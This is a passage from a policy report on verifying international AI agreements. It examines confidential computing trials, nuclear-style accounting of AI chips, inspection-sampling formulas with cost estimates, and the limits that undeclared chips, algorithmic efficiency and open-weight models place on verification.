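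Daley thinks fear of spying can create a vicious circle. The fear leads a state to restrict inspectors' access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. His example is the failure to agree a complete test ban in 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

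The circle is plausible, but nuclear history shows that states can get out of it. The same two governments were inspecting each other's missile bases 25 years later. Daley himself points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that later went into the 1996 test ban. He wants something similar for AI, on a much shorter timetable. He also wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, which means the inspected side can check for itself what a system collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that this could work for large-scale AI against a hostile state.

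### Trials so far

The most relevant demonstration involved the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Ben Harack wrote in Lawfare in April 2026 that the participants could inspect the code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. Baker's argument depends on this kind of privacy. But the participants wanted the test to succeed, and none of them was a government trying to steal a model or hide a violation. Baker and colleagues mention the pilot but still expect current versions of the technology to be hackable.

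Confidential computing is now sold commercially. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) lists a Microsoft service that hides users' inputs from the company running the model, and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper also tests a system, running on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud, that lets users inspect what an AI agent has disclosed to outside services on their behalf. This is a small working example of what Daley asks for, but it operates between a customer and a supplier, and a treaty would need it on a much larger scale. Ansari, relying partly on an older source, judged in April 2026 that confidential computing was suitable for limited checks on a single chip but could not yet cover a training run on thousands of chips.

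Anthropic has also committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to show which weights produced them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. An auditor could then tell whether the model in use is the one that passed its tests.

Other researchers are trying to do without any chip that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes splitting the light in a data centre's optical cables with non-electronic parts, so that recording all the traffic does not depend on a shared processor. The record would help to show whether a developer had declared its computing accurately, but not whether the computing was allowed. The design is detailed, but no demonstration device existed yet, and the paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop one.

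*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) includes such taps in a larger scheme in which confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives only signed fingerprints of the data. It later picks some of these fingerprints at random, and the developer must enter the matching data into a secure environment that releases an answer in an agreed format.

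Random sampling keeps the exposure small. If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean checks would give a verifier 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the work was in violation. This assumes that a check always detects a violation in the work it examines, and 1% of a very large data centre's work could still be a lot. The scheme also depends on the secure environment. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports from a workshop on these systems that moving confidential information into such a facility is a key challenge.

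The toughest trial has yet to produce results. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project to install verification equipment on 16 H100 chips doing real work at a government-funded research institute. The equipment will check where the chips are, how they are used and which model they have loaded. The institute will then attack the system using a plan Lucid has not seen, and the results will be published even if the system fails. Lucid builds the equipment, so it has an interest in the trial succeeding, but it says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a review by Amodo, which tracks progress in the field. Amodo rates work on securing the servers that would re-run a developer's computations as not on track, and found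 that nobody had started testing that method against determined attackers.

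## Tracking AI chips: the supply chain, the proposed checks and their cost

The equipment in these trials can only check chips that a verifier already knows about. Shavit's inspectors, for example, draw their samples from a directory of chip owners, which somebody would have to compile and keep accurate. Baker models this job on how the IAEA accounts for uranium.

### Why count chips

Training a large AI model takes algorithms, data, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data take up very little space and are easy to copy. Heavy electricity use is hard to hide, but most electricity goes to other uses. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that computing power was the least intrusive of these resources to account for.

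The most advanced chips also come from very few places. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear analogy but agrees on this point. Nvidia dominates design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production, relying on machines from a single supplier, ASML. Baker noted in 2023 that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories. Uranium mines, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are more dispersed, so an AI inspector would have an easier job in this respect.

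Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in some respects. Chips, unlike nuclear materials, don't emit particles that reveal their presence. Uranium also needs extra processing before it can be used in a bomb, and inspectors can look for that. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Finding highly enriched uranium where it shouldn't be is alarming in itself, but without on-chip verification, confirming that 10,000 chips are where their owner said they were shows little about how they are being used.

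### From the factory to the scrapheap

Baker's appendix describes in some detail how chip accounting could work, though he says it is "not a policy suggestion". He wants to show that methods with successful nuclear precedents could be used to account for chips, and he focuses on these methods because their politics are better understood.

The hypothetical treaty has three main rules. Every cutting-edge AI chip must have a unique identifier and any other features the parties agree on. States must tell an international body the locations of all these chips and of the machines that make them. Chips good enough for a data centre are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them.

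A state that wanted secret chips might start by making more than it reported. Instruments on a factory's machines would record their output, and inspectors would compare the factory's purchases of materials with its declared production. Monitors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments, as they did at missile assembly plants. Inspectors would also check the building against its declared layout to find hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. States would look for undeclared factories using satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections of suspicious sites.

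Cameras would record the chips in transit, and the vehicles would carry GPS devices. At the data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared list and ask the operator to produce those chips. This resembles an IAEA inventory check. An operator who couldn't find a chip might claim to have just shipped it elsewhere, so Baker suggests requiring operators to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on. Inspectors would also count the chips in server rooms, search areas that supposedly contained none, and watch the exits in case staff moved hidden chips out before inspectors reached them. They would examine a random sample of chips for tampering.

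At the end of a chip's life, inspectors and unattended cameras would monitor its destruction, much as American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of each other's missiles under the INF Treaty. Owners could instead store old chips until they were obsolete.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. For each route to a secret site that he considers, at least two checks might catch the chips on the way, and at least two more might find them after they arrive. Whistleblowers and other human sources are the fifth layer. He counts three layers against tampering with declared chips: inspections, cameras and human sources.

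Baker tentatively considers this system highly reliable. He thinks some layers could detect each attempted violation with a probability of at least 90%. He bases this estimate on how well similar nuclear methods worked, and nobody has tested the system on chips. The layers are also not fully independent, because cameras, gate monitors and inspectors all need the host government's consent. A government that stops admitting inspectors, as Iran did, disables most of the layers at once.

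### How many checks, and at what price

Baker estimates the number of chips that inspectors would have to examine each year with this formula:

checks per year = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

N is the number of chips inspectors sample from, M is the number a serious violation would need, p is the chance of detection inspectors want, and F is the number of rounds of checks per year. In one round, the chance that *n* checks all miss the offending chips is (1 − M/N)ⁿ. The formula gives the *n* at which this chance falls to 1 − p.

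Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips, which he calls very conservative because it is far more than industry was making. He assumes that a violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. For comparison, Google trained its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips over two months. To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation with one round of inspections a year, inspectors would need about 580,000 checks if the violation used 10,000 chips, and about 58,000 if it used 100,000.

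Baker estimates that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities. It also checks 25,000 seals. The AI inspectors would therefore do from about a third to three and a half times as much work as the IAEA.

Inspections also interrupt production. If the average nuclear energy facility loses two days a year to them, the loss is about 0.002% of world product. For AI, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, and that AI chips account for all of world product, which greatly exaggerates the cost. Even so, his estimate is only 0.006%. It assumes that nobody can use ordinary consumer chips as a loophole and that inspectors can verify a factory's output without stopping its machines. Baker warns that costs could be much higher if the machines had to stop, and he describes all these figures as extremely rough.

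The number of checks is much smaller with recent data. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips had the combined power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026. The stock had tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so it would now equal about 45 million H100s if it tripled again. For M, Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

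| Chips in the world (N) | Chips needed for a violation (M) | Checks for one yearly round, p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 10,000 | 580,000 |
| 2.5 billion (Baker's assumption) | 100,000 | 58,000 |
| 15 million (January 2026) | 10,000 | 3,500 |
| 15 million (January 2026) | 100,000 | 340 |
| 45 million (if the stock tripled in 2026) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 45 million (if the stock tripled in 2026) | 100,000 | 1,000 |

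The recent figures measure computing power in H100-equivalents, so they only approximate the number of physical chips. One round of checks a year may also be too slow, since a violator could finish training between rounds. But even monthly rounds, with 15 million chips and an M of 100,000, would take only about 4,100 checks a year, a fortieth of the IAEA's total.

An inspectorate would probably want to be confident about each country separately. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If China has 1.5 million of the 15 million chips, the inspectorate would need about 33 checks a year there, according to the formula, to find 100,000 offending chips.

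Thirty-three checks would be a very light inspection of a superpower's AI industry. The number is so low because the formula covers only chips the state has declared. Random checks will soon expose a state that declares 100,000 chips and then removes or alters them, but they cannot select chips it never declared.

### Chips that nobody declared

Baker's design is weakest for chips made before the treaty. Gate monitors and production records cannot show where a chip went years earlier, so inspectors would have to rely on human sources and searches for secret sites.

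Tracking AI chips would first require a complete inventory, which outsiders can only estimate. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that between 113,000 and 191,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, were sold in the first quarter of 2022. Companies' sales records would be much more exact, but a record of the first sale doesn't show who has the chip now.

Smuggling makes this worse. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably already reached China illegally. They give no source for this range, so it is weak evidence. But if M is 100,000, even the low end would be enough for a violation if someone gathered the chips in one place.

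Nuclear inspectors could sometimes check a state's first declaration against physical evidence, which is how they caught North Korea understating its plutonium. Inspecting a data centre, however, would not show how many chips its owner keeps elsewhere.

A large secret cluster would be conspicuous because of the power it needs. One H100 uses about 700 watts, similar to an average American home, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a fair-sized city. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be very useful for finding sites with more than 10,000 H100s, which have large buildings, substations and distinctive heat. If an owner buried the power lines, satellites would probably show the digging. They even consider sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since smelters use comparable amounts of power and could conceal a data centre.

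However, a satellite image does not show what kind of chips are inside a building, so someone still has to go inside or have a good source who has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. Most large data centres would therefore be false alarms, and some run classified government networks that a state would be reluctant to open to inspectors.

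Satellites are also much less useful for finding small clusters, which matters more under some rules than others. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in 12 days, and 100 could reach it in about four months. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding 1,000 chips, and do not list them as useful for finding 100. Satellites seem far more promising for a rule that applies only to runs on 100,000 chips.

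### Gathering the chips into declared sites

The draft treaty would require even small clusters to move to declared sites that inspectors can visit. The rule would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction.

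In an appendix to the draft, states would register larger clusters first. Clusters of 10,000 or more chips would be registered on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100, while those with about 16 chips could take until the second year. This schedule conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty's text, but it is more sensible because each date is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the training limit.

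With fewer sites, inspectors would travel less and there would be fewer places to hide things. Another advantage, according to Scher and colleagues, is that other states could disable the chips more easily if a government broke the treaty. A government that has watched the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites may see that risk as a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

Chip producers would also have to take part. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status complicates any treaty. Nuclear inspections offer a useful precedent, because Taiwan accepts them through an agreement with the IAEA and the United States even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

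Huawei and other Chinese companies already make AI chips. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, Chinese companies are likely to catch up eventually, and the current concentration of the supply chain is temporary. The commentary argues that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

This objection is strong against a treaty that leaves China out, but much weaker if China has joined, because inspectors could then monitor Chinese factories too. The IAEA can inspect a state that enriches its own uranium without anyone having a monopoly on enrichment. However, more chip producers would mean more factories to inspect, and a state that can build its own chip-making machines would be harder to catch through its suppliers' sales records.

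### Better algorithms and copied models

A complete count of chips is less useful if a violation needs fewer of them every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

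This trend would quickly make inspections expensive. The number of checks is roughly proportional to N/M, so if the world's stock of chips triples each year while M falls to a third of its previous value, the number of checks grows ninefold each year. The 340 checks in the table would become about 250,000 after three years, well above the IAEA's workload.

In 2023 Baker suggested in a footnote that states could keep adjusting their threshold so that it always covered high-risk training. That cannot go on forever. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

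Klyman and Piliero raise a different problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which is that very little can stop a model from spreading after its developer releases it openly. Downloading a file is far less conspicuous than shipping reactors or centrifuges across a border. Users can also cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. Klyman and Piliero do accept that advanced chips are a finite physical input, like the materials for a bomb, and that governments could use them to control who builds the most advanced models.

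This matters for Baker's example rule on cyber capability. In November 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a model like this is over the agreed limit, finding the chips that trained it won't undo its release. Detection has to come before release, so slow inspections are a bigger problem for AI than they were for missiles. Even the strict draft treaty does not try to recall models people have already downloaded, and only limits how much further training they can receive.

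In 2025 Baker and colleagues accepted that states probably cannot indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. They proposed using verification to oversee models at or near the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and use them for defence before everybody has them. This aim is more modest than non-proliferation, and it answers much of the criticism. The AI Frontiers commentary itself describes export controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up.

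Watching only the frontier would also keep the number of checks down, because M would rise as the leading developers grow. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, faster than the world's stock grew. If training runs grow at a similar pace, N/M need not rise.

Governments might not be able to prepare their defences in time. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer with a ninth of the leader's chips could match the leader's current model in about two years. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could gain more time by restricting chip production, and perhaps expensive experiments on algorithms, but they call this costly.

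Scher and colleagues doubt that having more time to build defences would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. They therefore want to ban both large training runs and research that makes AI more capable. Counting chips would do little to enforce the research ban, so they would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.
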